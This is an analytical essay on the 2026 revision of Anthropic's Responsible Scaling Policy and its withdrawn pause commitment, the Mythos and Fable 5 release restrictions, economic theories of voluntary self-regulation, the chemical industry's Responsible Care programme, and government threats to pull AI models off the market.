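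Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the most significant update so far. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It still promised to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, until it had a strong argument that the model was safe. That promise applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It also promised to delay if all the relevant competitors had strong protections and its own were weaker.

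Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic replaced the old rule with public safety goals that it does not treat as binding and with risk reports on its models every three to six months, some of which get outside review. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) did not restore the general promise to pause.

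The original pause promise lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's reporting rule. When it announced the RSP's third version, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to build classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, but it did not list a pause in training among the policy's achievements.

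### Anthropic's reasons, and the replies

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had found the danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. Second, federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". The company more bluntly mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

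Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly weakening a promise is better than making its terms meaningless, because outsiders can see how it was weakened.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments from any lab worthless. He wrote in a second essay that people had relied on these promises when making important decisions.

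An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

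The published versions of the policy only partly support the defence. Anthropic always had a procedure for changing the policy, but the exception it stated in 2023 was for an emergency close to global catastrophe. The warning about ordinary competitors came a year later, and concerned only a rival that had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without proper safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, had "not yet arisen".

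Anthropic therefore changed its promise while keeping it was still practical. The change does not seem to have broken the policy's rules, which allowed amendments. But people had good reason to take the pause commitment as firm, since Anthropic had advertised it that way.

### The 63 days before Fable 5

Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview six weeks after dropping its general promise to pause. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in force at the time did not require it to withhold the model. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had amended the RSP to make clear that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

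The first version of the RSP might have required a similar restriction on Mythos. Before releasing a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, Anthropic had to have experts try to get dangerous help from it, including help with hacking. The policy also allowed Anthropic to give such a model to a small group of vetted users, much as it later did through Project Glasswing. It is uncertain whether Mythos would have qualified, because Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By the time Anthropic restricted Mythos, its written rules on hacking had become weaker. In the second version, it was only "considering" restricted access or gradual release for models with advanced hacking abilities.

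The restriction on models of this class lasted 63 days, from 7 April to 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale. OpenAI took 264 days to release GPT-2 in full, but that model had far less commercial value. Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so each week of delay was expensive.

When Anthropic first announced Mythos, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, as Axios recalled on the day of Fable's release. It did not promise to wait for any particular length of time. On that wording, Anthropic did not break a promise when it released Fable with new safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for approved users.

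But Anthropic alone judged whether it had met the condition. If it had named a test in April, such as a set number of hours in which outside experts failed to find a universal jailbreak, outsiders could have checked the result.

### Promising in order to avoid a law

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies may restrain themselves when no law requires it in order to discourage people from campaigning for regulation. Campaigners have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If companies voluntarily reduce a harm far enough, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies that effort and expense.

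The model has three stages. Firms choose how much to do voluntarily, consumers decide whether to campaign for more, and the firms then produce and sell their goods under the resulting rules. Firms anticipate this and do just enough to keep consumers from campaigning, provided it costs less than the law would.

These invented numbers illustrate the idea and leave out what firms spend on lobbying. Suppose every $1 million of precautions is worth $2 million to the public. If the firms do nothing, a campaign will produce a law that makes them spend $60 million on precautions, worth $120 million. Every $1 million they have already spent voluntarily reduces the additional spending the law requires by $500,000. If they have spent $40 million, the law adds only $40 million more, worth $80 million.

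| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary spending needed to prevent it | Cheapest choice for the firms |
|---|---|---|
| $120 million | None | Do nothing |
| $80 million | $40 million | Spend $40 million and avoid the law |
| $40 million | $80 million | Wait for the law and spend $60 million |

When a campaign costs $80 million, both sides gain from self-regulation. The firms save $20 million, and the public gets precautions worth $80 million without having to campaign, compared with a net benefit of $40 million from a campaign. When campaigning is cheap, firms have no reason to act early, because heading off a campaign would require them to do more than the law would demand. According to the 1998 working paper, governments can therefore discourage self-regulation by making it too easy for consumers to intervene.

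The same paper has some evidence for the theory. US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered them. Releases were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, which the economists used to measure the threat of regulation. They adjusted for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups.

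The model assumes that firms cannot undo their precautions, for instance because they have built cleaner factories, whereas AI companies can withdraw a promise. In the example, if the cost of a campaign rose from $80 million to $120 million, firms that could withdraw their $40 million of precautions would do so. The theory therefore predicts that revocable promises will last about as long as the threat that produced them.

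The 2023 commitments fit the first half of this explanation well, since the companies made them while senators were discussing licences and a new agency. Anthropic's policy fits less well. The company weakened its promise after the prospect of federal regulation had receded, and gave that as one of its reasons. But from the beginning it had hoped its policy would help shape laws rather than prevent them, and in 2026 it complained that without a law its competitors did not have to follow.

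Companies may also join voluntary environmental schemes to get fewer inspections, a possibility Innes and Sam (2008) discuss. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that officials may offer a weak voluntary programme because political opposition makes a stronger measure impossible. This plausibly describes Trump's June order, which survived only after his advisers had argued over whether even voluntary testing went too far.

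### What happened in the chemical industry

In the 1980s the public lost confidence in the American chemical industry, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme that all its members had to join. It had more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. By the time of the main study, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

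In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories had to send to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

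Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and, in the main analysis, improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that membership had no visible benefit and possibly did slight harm.

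Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, which helps reconcile the result with the theory of Maxwell and colleagues. Public emissions figures and the threat of regulation may have pushed every chemical company to improve, while joining the programme added nothing measurable. However, the study covers only one industry and explains little of the variation between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

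King and Lenox attribute the failure to opportunism. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and nobody would punish it. A later paper by Lenox, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each firm a reason to leave the effort to others.

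The nuclear power industry seems to have done better with a similar arrangement. Its association inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry also had fewer companies, and they competed less. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the result.

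Responsible Care later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry spokesman answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called compulsory compliance and auditing remarkable for a programme that some people thought was started to prevent regulation. A weak scheme can therefore last and improve. But the researchers could expose its weakness only because the law required factories to publish their emissions. AI developers publish nothing comparable, so Wang and colleagues had to grade them on what they chose to disclose.

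### Does an unpredictable threat help?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could take an AI model off the market within hours, on grounds that nobody could have known in advance. American AI developers now have reason to fear a penalty that did not threaten the chemical companies. That threat may make voluntary testing last longer or end sooner.

One argument that voluntary commitments will last is that officials can be opportunistic and threaten individual companies. Such a threat gives a company its own reason to comply, and officials can carry it out without Congress. A threat against the whole industry is weaker because each company can hope that others will do enough to prevent a law. Uncertainty can also help, since a developer that doesn't know exactly what officials will tolerate will probably leave a margin instead of stopping just short of the limit. Companies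 became more accommodating that summer. Anthropic promised earlier access to its models and quicker reports of jailbreaks, and OpenAI limited a release because officials asked it to.

The opposing argument is that a threat encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes the penalty less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shutdown would cost a developer $100 million. If developers that cooperate have a 20 percent chance of being shut down and others have a 60 percent chance, cooperating saves an expected $40 million. If the chance is 40 percent either way, cooperating saves nothing. Anthropic had warned officials about Fable and let them test its safeguards, but it still lost the product for 18 days.

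The theory of Maxwell and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the government can intervene very easily, a company would have to do a great deal to prevent intervention, and may decide to wait for orders instead. The threat of intervention also depends on who is in office, since a new administration could drop it without changing any law.

Developers do not seem to have become more secretive so far. Anthropic reported its own incidents in October, and both Anthropic and OpenAI told officials about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. However, these are only the cases that became public, so they would not include a company that kept quiet.

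The threat seems more likely to keep developers in the programme than to make them do more than officials ask. Developers have reason to stay on good terms with a government that can shut down a product, but less reason to volunteer awkward findings if doing so gives them no protection. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the grounds on which it would act against a model, so that developers know what conduct would keep them safe. It could still keep the detailed tests secret and the timing of its checks unannounced.
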